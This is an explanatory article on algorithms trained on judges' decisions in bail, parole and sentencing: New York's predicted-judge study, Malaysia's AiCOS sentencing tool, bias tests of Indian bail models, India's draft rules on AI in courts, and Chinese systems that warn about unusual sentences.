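If judges decide inconsistently, a model of their usual decisions might do better. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using records of 758,027 New York defendants from the same five years. Their main algorithm predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear. They also trained a second algorithm, the predicted judge, on the judges' decisions in the same records. It uses a defendant's case file to estimate the chance that a judge would jail them.

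Because of selective labels, the researchers could test the predicted judge only by adding detentions to those real judges had ordered. They grouped the real judges by leniency and started with the defendants released by the most lenient group, whose outcomes were all on record. They then used the predicted judge to select more of these defendants to detain, starting with those it rated most likely to be jailed by a judge. They compared the results with those of the second most lenient group of real judges, who had seen similar defendants and jailed more of them.

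In the 2017 working-paper version, that second group had 9.9% fewer failures than the most lenient judges and detained 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants. The predicted judge achieved the same reduction by detaining 4.7 points more, or 47 extra people in jail per 1,000 defendants instead of 66.

The model outperformed the judges it imitated, even though it learned nothing about who came back to court. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of the paper's authors, explain why in another article. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. Behavioral scientists call this inconsistency noise.

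*Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* has a compact way of writing this down:

Y = fⱼ(X) + ε

Judge j's decision is Y = fⱼ(X) + ε, where fⱼ is the judge's usual way of treating the facts X and ε is an error that the facts don't explain. A model trained on every judge's cases learns something like the average of all the fⱼ and has no ε, so it removes inconsistency both between judges and within each judge.

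Suppose 100 defendants have short records and a 10% risk of missing court, and another 100 have long records and a 30% risk. Judges jail 30 of the first group and 60 of the second, but within each group the decision depends on which judge is on duty and the judge's mood that afternoon. They detain 90 people and prevent 21 missed appearances, 3 in the first group and 18 in the second. A model trained to predict these decisions would assign a 30% chance of jail to everyone in the first group and a 60% chance to everyone in the second. If the court detained the people with the highest predicted chance of jail first, it could prevent the same 21 missed appearances by detaining 70 people, all from the second group.

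Averaging may not always work. If the judges had picked those 30 people with short records because of something real that wasn't in the files, averaging would lose that information. The New York result suggests that, among the defendants it covers, judges' private impressions added more noise than useful information.

### What averaging leaves in

Averaging judges' decisions cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that most judges make in the same direction. Ashesh Rambachan, who explained bias reversal in his work on police searches, estimated in a later paper that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct risk from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Where those judges make the same mistake, a model of the average judge will make it too, but to a lesser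 degree.

Racial bias that judges share may even grow when a model trained on their decisions ranks defendants. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants all have the same risk, and judges jail 30 of the white defendants and 50 of the Black defendants. A model that can tell the groups apart will accurately predict a 30% chance of jail for each white defendant and 50% for each Black defendant. If the court then jails the 80 defendants with the highest predictions, all 80 will be Black, and the court will prevent no more failures than before because everyone was equally risky. The judges' inconsistency had let 50 of the Black defendants go free, and under the ranking only 20 do.

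The theorem on decision labels gives the direction of this inheritance but little information about its size, which depends largely on the model's inputs. A model without race or a proxy for it must give the same score to a white and a Black defendant whose files are identical. Arnold and colleagues found that adjusting for charge, criminal history and other recorded facts reduced their estimate of discrimination only from 4.2 to 3.5 points. Most of the discrimination was therefore between people with similar files, and a model that predicts the judge from those files alone could not copy that part directly.

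So a predicted judge might be less biased than New York's real judges. But that inference rests on a fairly simple adjustment, and a flexible model with many more inputs could infer a defendant's race much better. The cut-off could then widen any remaining difference. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test whether the predicted judge was less biased, and their racial comparisons cover only the algorithm trained on failures to appear. The predicted judge's saving in detentions is a measure of efficiency, not evidence that it treated Black and white defendants more equally.

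### Averaging over a parole board

Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team used its model of judges' decisions mainly to understand judges' mistakes. Ryan Copus and Hannah Laqueur, who study parole, have proposed using this kind of model to correct decisions, an approach they call synthetic crowdsourcing. The model is trained on the past decisions of many parole commissioners and estimates how they would decide a new case on average.

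If two commissioners hear similar prisoners, and one grants parole to 40% of them while the other grants it to 20%, a prisoner's freedom depends partly on which commissioner hears the case. The model's estimate for a prisoner is the same whichever commissioner is sitting. A board could give commissioners that estimate as advice, or use it to find decisions that differ greatly from it and should be reviewed.

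The argument for using decisions as labels is also stronger for parole than for bail. New York's bail judges had one narrow legal aim, and court records show fairly well whether they achieved it for the people they released. A parole board may also care about remorse, punishment or the victim's family, and no database records whether it judged those correctly. A model trained only on rearrests leaves these concerns out, while one trained on the board's decisions includes whatever the board cared about, roughly in proportion to how much it cared.

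A model trained to predict the parole board's decisions also learns the board's mistakes. In a later study of parole in New York, Laqueur and Copus predicted arrests instead of decisions. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the overall arrest rate or the rate for violent felonies, while also eliminating racial disparities in release. They call the estimate conservative, though it depends on estimating how people the board kept in prison would have behaved if released.

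If they are right, the typical decision was much too cautious. Averaging over commissioners would have made the board more consistent but left most of those prisoners in prison. An average is a good target when people's decisions are scattered around the right answer, but not when nearly all of them err in the same direction.

### Entrenching a prejudice or exposing it

When judges differ, a defendant who would do badly before most of them may still get a fairer one. By the New York estimates, about one judge in eight showed no gap against Black defendants. The main objection to a predicted judge is that a court that follows a model of the average judge removes this chance. The next version of the model would then train on decisions that the first version had shaped, so the old prejudice would reappear as apparent agreement among judges.

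Arnold and colleagues could measure discrimination in New York only because some judges there were more lenient than others. If every judge followed the same model, there would be no lenient judges to extrapolate from, and nobody would learn how the people it always jails would have behaved if released. The court would have to release some of them at random or lose an important way of checking the model.

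Defenders of such models reply that prejudice is easier to find in a model than in a person. A researcher can change one fact in a file, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes, but can't have a judge decide a past case afresh with a different defendant. *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* suggests checking whether models of different judges give different predictions for the same facts, and whether some judges are harder to predict than others, which may mean that something outside the record is swaying them. It is also a bad sign if a model can predict a judge's decision before it has any facts about the case.

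Ludwig and Mullainathan took this furthest in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), a study of mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a model to predict from the photograph alone whether a judge would jail the defendant. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. (That means up to half of what a model could predict from the available data, which is a good deal less than half of all the differences between decisions.)

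A model of this kind doesn't show which facial features matter, so the researchers used a second model to generate pairs of artificial faces. The two faces in a pair looked much alike, but the first model gave one a higher chance of jail. People looked at the pairs and tried to describe the difference. They first identified grooming, and defendants who looked well groomed were less likely to go to jail. The researchers then looked for a difference that grooming didn't explain, and people described one face as heavier or fuller. Judges jailed heavy-faced defendants less often too. Race and other demographic facts didn't fully explain either pattern, and people familiar with the courts didn't already know about them.

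The photographs can't show that better grooming would have kept anyone out of jail. Someone who looks dishevelled soon after an arrest may be drunk, ill or homeless, and the judge may learn that in other ways. But judges see details of a defendant's appearance that court databases leave out. The study found two such details by training a model to predict judges' decisions, with no plan to use the model to make decisions.

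The mug-shot model could be used to identify what was associated with jail using only the judges' decisions. Showing that a difference is unfair also requires data on outcomes and a way to estimate the missing ones.

Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas that would force judges to equalise their treatment of white and Black defendants. When set with the researchers' own estimates, quotas for the most discriminatory judges reduced average discrimination by 36%, and quotas for all judges nearly eliminated it. Quotas based on raw release gaps instead could overcorrect, producing a small amount of discrimination against white defendants.

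Even a sound measurement may not win a case. Equal protection claims under the US Constitution fall under the disparate treatment doctrine, which requires a defendant to prove that someone meant to discriminate. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's death penalty despite statistical evidence of large racial disparities, because the statistics didn't prove that anyone in McCleskey's own case had meant to discriminate. Disparate impact claims don't require intent, but they are available only under statutes that allow them. Arnold and colleagues think that one such statute, which covers programs with federal funding, may apply to state and local courts.

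## Malaysia: sentences recommended from past sentences

Magistrates in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have used a sentencing tool since February 2020. It is of the same general kind as the model of New York's judges, which never advised a court. After a guilty plea or conviction, the magistrate enters facts about the case, and the tool recommends a sentence based on those that earlier judges passed. Its label is therefore a human decision, and Rambachan and Roth's result predicts that models trained on such labels inherit bias.

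Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm, developed the tool with the judiciary. The courts later renamed it Artificial Intelligence in Court Sentencing, or AiCOS, The Sun reported. Magistrates don't have to follow its recommendations. Malaysia called it a "non-binding guideline for judges" in a submission to the UN's human rights office, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026).

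### What the tool learned from

At its launch the tool covered two offences: drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). Later accounts differ on whether both states used it for both offences. The courts also planned to add theft from a dwelling, under section 380 of the Penal Code.

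The training data came from cases in the two states between 2014 and 2019. The judiciary's public statements give those years but not the number of cases, which matters because a sentence can depend on many facts at once. A tool that sorted defendants into four age bands and four bands of drug weight, and recorded whether they were employed, married, male and Malaysian, would have 256 possible combinations, so even 2,560 cases would supply only ten for each on average. A model needs fewer cases if it treats each fact as raising or lowering the sentence by a fixed amount, but it may then miss effects that appear only when two facts occur together.

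Accounts of the inputs differ slightly. Liew reports in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* that Abang Iskandar, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, listed employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. "Acquittals" may be a slip for "convictions", since using acquittals would let a failed prosecution affect a later sentence. The Oxford Institute lists prior criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs as inputs to the version that courts on the Malay Peninsula received in 2021.

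The tool shows magistrates percentages as well as a recommended sentence. Simon Siah, a Sarawak lawyer, told The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022) that it gives the likelihood of prison or a fine for the offence, along with typical prison terms and fine amounts. In the first case, it recommended ten months with a probability of 54%. The 54% might be the share of similar defendants who received about ten months, or a model's estimate of how likely such a sentence was. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, a commentary on the case, Khong and Ho (2022) had to hypothesise about what the percentage meant and what components the system had. They discuss linear regression, which could predict a number of months, and logistic regression, which could predict the chance of a particular kind of sentence.

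### The first two sentences

On 19 February 2020, Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, appeared before magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah. He had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) describes the hearing.

Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected that the court should consider only material presented in the courtroom. He accepted that the magistrate could ignore the recommendation, but feared it would influence her anyway. He also argued that using the tool breached Article 5(1) of the Federal Constitution, which allows the state to take away a person's liberty only in accordance with law, and Article 8(1), which guarantees equality before the law.

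According to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020), Kakayun replied that the tool would use data based on both sides' arguments to help her decide. Ismail asked for less than five months because the amount was so small. The tool recommended ten months, and Kakayun imposed twelve, to run alongside an eight-month sentence Modili was already serving for taking drugs.

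Kakayun added the two months as a deterrent, to send a clear message to offenders and potential offenders. But if earlier magistrates had also sentenced to deter, the ten months already included some allowance for deterrence, and she may have counted it twice. Leniency can be counted twice too, so a magistrate who takes a month off because a defendant is young needs to know whether the tool has already done so.

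The other defendant that day, Christopher Moinol, was 26 and had 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, sixteen times as much as Modili. The tool recommended nine months, one month less than for Modili, and Kakayun followed the recommendation. Modili's other drug case or some other fact may explain the difference, but Ismail, who represented both men, had no way to check. Two years later, The Star reported that lawyers and the public still had no access to the tool.

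Defendants hear the recommendation before the court settles their plea. David Wong, the chief judge at the time, considered this an improvement because Modili could decide whether to keep his guilty plea knowing the likely sentence. It also means a biased recommendation can affect a defendant's plea before it affects the sentence.

### How often magistrates agreed

A 2020 study by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank, found that judges followed the recommended sentence in a third of the cases it analysed, according to *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022). Some judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave higher ones because they thought the recommendation too weak a deterrent. This figure describes the pilot's first months and may not hold for later years.

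Four cases for which both the recommendation and the result are public show the same mixture:

| Defendant | Offence | Recommended | Imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Modili, 2020 | 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months |
| Christopher Moinol, 2020 | 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months |
| Adrian Kheung, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 |
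| Sukerdi bin Damit, appeal in 2025 | 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months |

The agreement rate doesn't measure how much the tool influences sentences. A magistrate who planned to impose five months, saw a recommendation of ten and imposed nine would count as departing from the tool, although it had nearly doubled the sentence. A rate of one in three therefore counts against the worry Ismail described to Chandran, that "the AI acts like a senior judge" whom young magistrates won't question, but doesn't rule it out. To measure the effect, the courts could show magistrates the recommendation in a random half of cases and compare the sentences with those in the other half. They have published no such trial.

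Neither the courts nor Sarawak Information Systems has published figures comparing recommendations or sentences by ethnicity, nationality or sex. As a first step, they could publish the average recommended and imposed sentences for similar offences in each group. These would show whether the recommendations differ between groups and whether magistrates' departures from them narrow or widen the difference. The Virginia study of departures suggests that a judge's freedom to depart from a recommendation is not enough to protect a group.

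### What removing race could do

Sarawak Information Systems told critics that it had removed the "race" variable from the algorithm. The Khazanah study called such measures valuable but said they did not make the system perfect. How well removing race could work depends on the remaining inputs.

In an invented example, two ethnic groups each have 100 defendants who committed the same offence. Past magistrates sentenced everyone in group A to 6 months and everyone in group B to 12. In group A, 80 people have jobs and all 100 are Malaysian citizens. In group B, 40 have jobs and 50 are citizens. The table shows what a model would recommend on average if it could use only one of these facts.

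| Fact the model uses | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Employment | 8.5 months | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| Nationality | 8 months | 10 months | 2 months |

Removing ethnicity shrinks the average gap here by at least two-thirds, but the remaining bias falls on anyone whose recorded traits are more common in group B. The model that uses employment recommends 8 months for people with jobs and 10.5 for people without, because most of the jobless defendants are in group B. A jobless defendant in group A, who would have received 6 months from the old magistrates, now gets a recommendation of 10.5. AiCOS reportedly uses employment, nationality, marital status and other facts, and a combination usually predicts ethnicity better than any one of them.

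Another method is to include ethnicity when training the model, then assign every defendant the same average value for ethnicity when making recommendations. In the example, the model would give no weight to jobs or citizenship, because they made no difference within either group, and would recommend 9 months for everyone. The company would need ethnicity in its training records both to do this and to check for a gap between groups, so deleting it from the records as well as the model would make any remaining bias harder to find.

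Neither method addresses nationality as a source of bias in its own right. If magistrates gave foreigners longer sentences for being foreign, nationality is more than a proxy for race, and a model that uses it can learn the prejudice directly. Judges may have lawful reasons to consider some personal circumstances, but the judiciary has not publicly explained why nationality or marital status should affect the recommended sentence for possessing a given amount of a drug.

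### Consistency as a legal value

The judiciary defends the tool as a way to make sentences more consistent. Wong said people everywhere complain that one defendant gets a year in prison while another gets only a fine. If two people did the same thing in the same circumstances, their punishment should not depend on which courtroom they were in. On this view, there is a reason beyond convenience to use past sentences as labels. As with parole, no database records the right answer, and the practice of many judges seems a more reasonable guide than the opinion of one.

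Karen Cheah, then president of the Malaysian Bar, agreed that sentences differed too much between courts but told The Star that a consistent sentence is not necessarily "fair or just". Suppose the averages of 6 and 12 months in the invented example came from two magistrates. One gave group A 4 months and group B 10, and the other gave them 8 and 14. If both start following a model that is given each defendant's group, everyone in group A gets 6 months and everyone in group B gets 12. Sentences no longer depend on which magistrate hears the case, but group B still gets 6 months more than group A.

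The tool makes nothing worse in the case of those two magistrates, but it would in the case of a third who had been giving everybody 9 months. If that magistrate follows the tool too, group B's sentences rise by 3 months and group A's fall by 3. Both sides can therefore appeal to equality before the law. The tool was meant to treat people equally, and Ismail relied on the constitution's equality clause to oppose it.

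The legal scholar Vincent Chiao argues that courts should compare sentencing algorithms with current practice, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book, replies that nobody can call a change an improvement without saying what it is supposed to improve. That seems right for AiCOS. A narrower spread of sentences is progress if the aim is for magistrates to agree with one another, but if the aim is equal punishment for equally serious crimes, the courts also have to check the gaps between groups.

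An average of past sentences also differs from a precedent, although Wong described the database in similar terms. A precedent gives reasons, so a lawyer can argue that they don't apply to the present case, and a higher court's decision outweighs a lower court's. An average may give an overturned sentence the same weight as any other. The High Court later reduced Modili's twelve-month sentence on appeal, and the judiciary has not said whether the tool's records replace such a sentence with the one set on appeal.

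Earlier recommendations may also influence new data. The Sabah and Sarawak courts launched a separate calculator for wildlife crimes in 2024 and plan to add AI to it in 2027. The New Straits Times (2024) reported that, to prepare, they are collecting the punishments judges impose while using the calculator.

Judges in peninsular Malaysia began trials of AiCOS in 2021, covering about 20 types of offence, but the Oxford Institute reports that the recommendations came from sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak. This also raised the question of which region's sentencing practice courts on the peninsula should be consistent with. A Kuala Lumpur magistrate fined Adrian Kheung RM1,800 when AiCOS recommended RM800 to RM1,000. Something about the case may have justified the higher fine, or magistrates in the capital may punish this offence more heavily than courts in Sabah and Sarawak.

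### Rulings and rules

Wong said in 2020 that nobody would know whether the tool was constitutional until someone tested it in court. Modili's appeal didn't settle the matter, because the High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why. The Oxford Institute's survey of cases up to July 2026 includes no ruling on Ismail's constitutional objections.

In 2025, the High Court in Sandakan, a city in Sabah, came closer to assessing a recommendation. Sukerdi bin Damit, whom a magistrate had jailed for ten months, argued that the tool had recommended an excessive sentence. The court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the principles of sentencing correctly and considered everything relevant. This reasoning leaves open whether the tool's data and method were sound.

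By 2025, AiCOS had been in use for about five years. That year, Harmindar Singh Dhaliwal, a former Federal Court judge who chairs Malaysia's Criminal Law Review Committee, said courts should test AI for bias, reliability and transparency before adopting it, according to The Sun's *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge*.

In July 2026 Malaysia still had no rules specifically for AI in criminal proceedings, and no mandatory training for the judges who use it. A proposed Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill would regulate developers and deployers of AI, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). The government's published plans for the bill, as the Oxford Institute describes them, contained no provisions on criminal procedure. In 2022 Foong Cheng Leong, who co-chaired the Malaysian Bar's intellectual property committee, had suggested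 that Parliament amend the Criminal Procedure Code so that defendants and their lawyers could see the recommended sentence before going to court. A lawyer could then argue, in his example, that someone who stole milk powder for a starving child deserves a different sentence from someone who stole a phone to sell online.

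## India: a bail predictor trained on Hindi court documents

In India, researchers have published the data and code for a research model that predicts bail decisions. This lets outsiders test it for bias, which they can't do with Malaysia's sentencing tool, AiCOS, because they have no access to it. Both use human decisions as labels.

Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) built the Hindi Legal Documents Corpus (HLDC) from the public website of the district courts in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. It holds 912,568 documents from cases filed between May 2019 and May 2021, and nearly a third of the documents concern bail. After discarding bail documents that their software couldn't divide cleanly into sections, the researchers had 176,849 left.

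The model uses the facts of the case and both sides' arguments to predict whether the judge granted bail. Judges granted it in 62% of cases, so always predicting bail would be right that often. The best models were right 82% of the time when trained on cases from every district, and 78% of the time in districts left out of training. Some errors may reflect the judges' inconsistency more than the model's weakness. For example, judges reached different decisions in two drug cases that differed only slightly in the amount seized.

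These scores probably overstate how well the models would predict decisions before a hearing, when the judge has not yet written up the case. The models were tested on facts taken from the same document as the decision, and a judge who has decided to refuse bail may describe the case differently or more briefly. In a later sample from the corpus, the facts and arguments averaged 396 words when the judge granted bail and 316 when the judge refused it.

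Kapoor and colleagues tried to keep bias out by replacing the names of people and places with a neutral tag. Their software found names by looking words up in lists, so it could miss a name that wasn't listed.

### Swapping Hindu and Muslim names

In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (2023), Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues used the names that remained to test a bail model for religious bias. They drew 10,000 cases at random and sorted them into 85 topics with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They then reduced each case to seven features: two crime categories, such as theft or murder, and five keywords from its two main topics. One case, in which the judge had refused bail, had the keywords "Mohammad", "cow slaughter", "animals" and "recovered".

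The researchers then trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to a case's features and estimates the chance that the judge refused bail. In cases whose keywords included a Hindu or Muslim name, they swapped it for a name from the other religion and left the other features unchanged. The table shows how much the swap changed the estimated chance of refusal.

| Crime | Gap |
|---|---|
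| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

These figures don't show which religion the model favoured, so the researchers also counted how often a new name reversed a prediction. In 11 murder cases where the model had predicted refusal, Hindu names changed the prediction to bail 69 times in total and Muslim names 53 times. In three dowry cases where it had predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to refusal 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. Girhepuje and colleagues conclude that the model favoured Hindus in the murder cases and was biased against them in the dowry cases.

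Hindu names reversed more predictions in both sets of cases, which may simply be because the researchers tried more of them. Trying more Hindu names would produce more reversals in both directions even if the model treated the two religions alike. The paper doesn't report how many names of each kind the researchers tried.

Judges granted bail in only 36% of the sample's cases, against 62% in the full corpus, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A random sample of 10,000 should rarely be off by more than about one percentage point. The figure is close to the 38% expected if someone had accidentally swapped the two labels. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but a swap would reverse every finding about which religion the model favours.

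### What a gap of 0.237 means

Girhepuje and colleagues describe their measure as a test of demographic parity, or equal rates of favourable predictions, which they write as

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the person's religion. A gap of 0.237 could mean that the average estimated chance of refusal is 40% for one group and 63.7% for the other. If the model's estimates became decisions, that would be 237 extra refusals per 1,000 applicants.

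Swapping names measures something slightly different from demographic parity, and the two tests agree only if the groups' cases are otherwise alike. A model might ignore names and refuse bail to 20% of people accused of theft and 60% of people accused of robbery. If 80 of 100 Hindu applicants are accused of theft and 20 of robbery, the model refuses 28. If 60 of 100 Muslim applicants are accused of theft and 40 of robbery, it refuses 36. The model violates demographic parity by 0.08, but swapping the names would not change any of its decisions.

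The paper doesn't specify whether its gaps average the differences with their plus and minus signs or only their sizes. Suppose a Muslim name raises the chance of refusal by 0.30 in one case and lowers it by 0.174 in another. The average size of the change is 0.237, but the average disadvantage to Muslims is only 0.063. If the gaps average only sizes, a model that reacts erratically to names would have a large gap without favouring either religion.

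### Biased judges, different cases or a bad model

If judges in Uttar Pradesh refused bail to Muslims more often than to Hindus in the same position, a model trained on their decisions could inherit the bias, as Rambachan and Roth's result on decision labels predicts. A gap between Muslims and Hindus in the model's predictions could therefore reflect biased judges, but it would also appear if the judges were fair and the model lacked a fact they had considered.

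A criminal record is one such fact, since none of the seven features is set aside for it. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, found that Indian High Courts granted bail to 74.6% of applicants without a record and 50.8% of those with one. Records could explain only a small part of the gap, even if they were more common among the Muslims in the sample and the model used a Muslim name as a proxy for one. At those rates, if half of one group and 30% of the other had records, the refusal rates would differ by less than 5 points. A gap of 23.7 points would require nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other to have a record.

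Several features of the model could have created a link between religion and refusal that doesn't exist in the courts. A decision tree usually needs words converted to numbers. If the researchers gave each word an arbitrary code, the tree may have split the codes at some number, grouping unrelated names together. The method also doesn't show that a name belongs to the defendant. In a murder or dowry case, it might be the victim's. Girhepuje and colleagues suggest another cause. Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh, and the model had more of their cases to learn from.

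A flawed model seems the most likely source of most of the gap, because the gap is large and its direction changes between crimes. One could check this by shuffling the names among the cases at random, retraining the tree and repeating the swaps. If the gap stayed near 0.237, religion could not be the cause. Girhepuje and colleagues write that their results "in no way indicate a bias in the judicial system of India".

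### Do Indian judges favour their own group?

*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 and found that judges showed almost no favouritism towards defendants from their own group. Court records don't give a person's religion, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer it from names. They checked 100 of its classifications by hand, and 97 were correct.

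The study then tested whether defendants did better before a judge of their own religion. The police station and the charge determine which courtroom hears a case, and judges rotate through the courtrooms every few months, so defendants have little control over which judge they get. The study compared defendants of the same religion who faced the same charge in the same court and month but came before judges of different religions.

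Sharing the judge's religion had no measurable effect on the chance of acquittal. The margin of error rules out an effect larger than 0.6 percentage points, whereas similar studies in other countries have often found effects of 5 to 20 points. The effects for gender and for shared last names, a rough proxy for caste, were also close to zero overall. However, judges may have favoured defendants of their own religion by about 2 points during Ramadan, though that estimate is uncertain, and they favoured defendants who shared an uncommon last name with them.

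This result is compatible with a gap in a bail model, because the study tests only whether judges favour people like themselves. If Hindu judges acquitted 20% of Hindus and 15% of Muslims, and Muslim judges did the same, the study would find no in-group bias, because nobody would gain from having a judge of their own religion. A model trained on those acquittals would still learn the 5-point gap. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a bias shared by all judges.

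They also excluded bail decisions from the analysis, so the judges they studied could be even-handed at trial but biased at bail hearings. Bias may also enter earlier, if police are more willing to arrest or charge Muslims. Relative to their share of the population, Muslims were 37% more likely to face robbery charges and 62% more likely to face charges for marriage offences, but 5% less likely to face murder charges. Such differences make names useful for prediction whenever the model's description of the crime is vague. The records can't show how much of the difference comes from the police.

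### Teaching a language model to ignore identity

Several of the researchers who tested the bail model later worked on a way to reduce bias in language models. In *InSaAF*, Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024) gave two small open models, LLaMA and LLaMA-2, the text of a criminal law and a sentence about what someone had done, then asked whether the law applied. In one example, the law covers murder and a Marathi man has planted a tree in a garden, so the correct answer is no.

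The researchers combined 15 sections of the Indian Penal Code with about 100 actions, and varied the person's region, religion, caste or gender. This produced about 74,000 prompts. Their fairness score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer for every identity in a category. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if most of a model's "yes" answers are right and it also finds most of the cases where "yes" is correct. The two combine into a Legal Safety Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

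Legal Safety Score = 2 × fairness × F1 / (fairness + F1)

LLaMA-2 shows why fairness alone isn't enough. Before any extra training, it answered "no" to almost every question. This treated all identities equally and was usually correct, because the right answer was "yes" for only about 7% of questions. But the model almost never recognised a crime, so its F1 score and Legal Safety Score were both close to zero.

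The fairness score is hard to compare across categories because the researchers used 32 regional identities and only two genders. A model that made random errors on 1% of prompts would answer about 98% of the gender questions consistently but only 72% of the regional ones, even if it had no regional bias.

As a remedy, Tripathi and colleagues fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples with correct answers. One version of the examples included the person's identity. The other replaced the name with an X and left the identity out, an idea they took from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society. Both versions raised the Legal Safety Score of both models and worked about equally well.

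Fine-tuning could work here because the researchers knew the right answers. For example, planting a tree isn't murder, whatever the planter's caste. Bail records contain only the judge's decision, so if that decision was biased, further training on it would reinforce the bias. Removing names from the records would help only partly, as with removing race from AiCOS. The test questions also followed the same template as the training examples, and the researchers make no claims about other tasks.

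### The bail systems of 2025

In 2025, Srivastava and colleagues proposed the Indian Bail Prediction System. They collected 150,430 judgments from five High Courts and used Microsoft's language model phi-4 to extract details such as age, health, criminal record and each side's arguments. They then trained phi-4 to predict the decision and write reasons for it. Its accuracy rose from 47% without training to 65% after training on case details, and to 79% when the training also included the text of the relevant laws.

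Courts had granted bail in roughly 74% of the applications, so the model's 79% accuracy may be only a small improvement on predicting bail every time. Its F1 score was 0.55. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the model may do worse on outcomes that are rare in the data.

The researchers present the system as a way to promote procedural fairness, but they did not test it for bias by religion, caste or gender. None of the 13 variables in their dataset records any of these, although the descriptions of the facts might reveal them. They found that applicants aged 65 or over received bail in 84.1% of cases, compared with 67.7% of those aged 18 to 30, and suggest that judges may see older people as less likely to flee. Because the system also produces written reasons, a model that has learned a prejudice from judges could also learn to give respectable legal grounds for it.

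Another 2025 project, *Judging by Appearances?*, does look for bias. It audits models that read both text and images by pairing Indian case documents with photographs from the Illinois prison system. This can show whether a defendant's face affects a bail prediction, but photographs of American prisoners are a poor way to test for bias by caste or religion in India.

### The Supreme Court's draft rules

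Indian courts may soon be unable to use any of these models. On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations for AI in courts and asked for comments. *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public* (2026) lists "human primacy" first among the draft's principles. The regulations would cover tribunals and every court in the country.

India's Supreme Court has released draft regulations that would bar AI from predicting bail outcomes, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*. That would seem to exclude a bail predictor even as an adviser. The draft also includes a rule, quoted in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), that "no judicial outcome shall be reached through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". By itself, this rule would allow a tool like Malaysia's,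 whose recommendations a magistrate can reject. Under the draft, courts could still use AI for legal research, translation and scheduling.

The immediate reason for the rules was a different problem. Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026) reports that lawyers and judges had relied on judgments that AI tools had invented, and that in one case the Supreme Court found that three of the cited judgments did not exist. In late November 2026, the Hindi news outlet Jagran still described the rules as a draft.

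## China: testing sentence predictors and language models for unequal treatment

Chinese courts already use past judgments to check judges' decisions, partly because sentences for similar crimes have long differed between judges and regions. Jiahui Shi (2022) calls these differences "a chronic and stubborn disease". Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion), examined nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for five kinds of crime and found that differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to average practice, but a few departed far from it.

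### Warnings about unusual sentences

Shi reports that the Supreme People's Court introduced a system in 2018 that lists past decisions similar to the current case. The court set out rules for such searches in 2020 and extended them to more cases in 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System*.

Some courts also tried software that alerts a judge's superiors when a judgment differs greatly from those in similar cases. The Diplomat (2019) called this an "abnormal judgment warning". At the time, courts used it mainly for criminal sentences. The Jamestown Foundation describes a system in which each court chooses the kinds of cases to flag, and a person then decides whether a higher court should step in. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork, reports that some platforms propose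 corrections to a draft judgment. It quotes a provincial High Court describing the change as a move to "algorithm-watching-person".

The Blavatnik School of Government's *China AI Justice Atlas* also lists a sentencing predictor called Xiao Baogong. China has no law specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, but the Supreme People's Court issued guidance in 2022.

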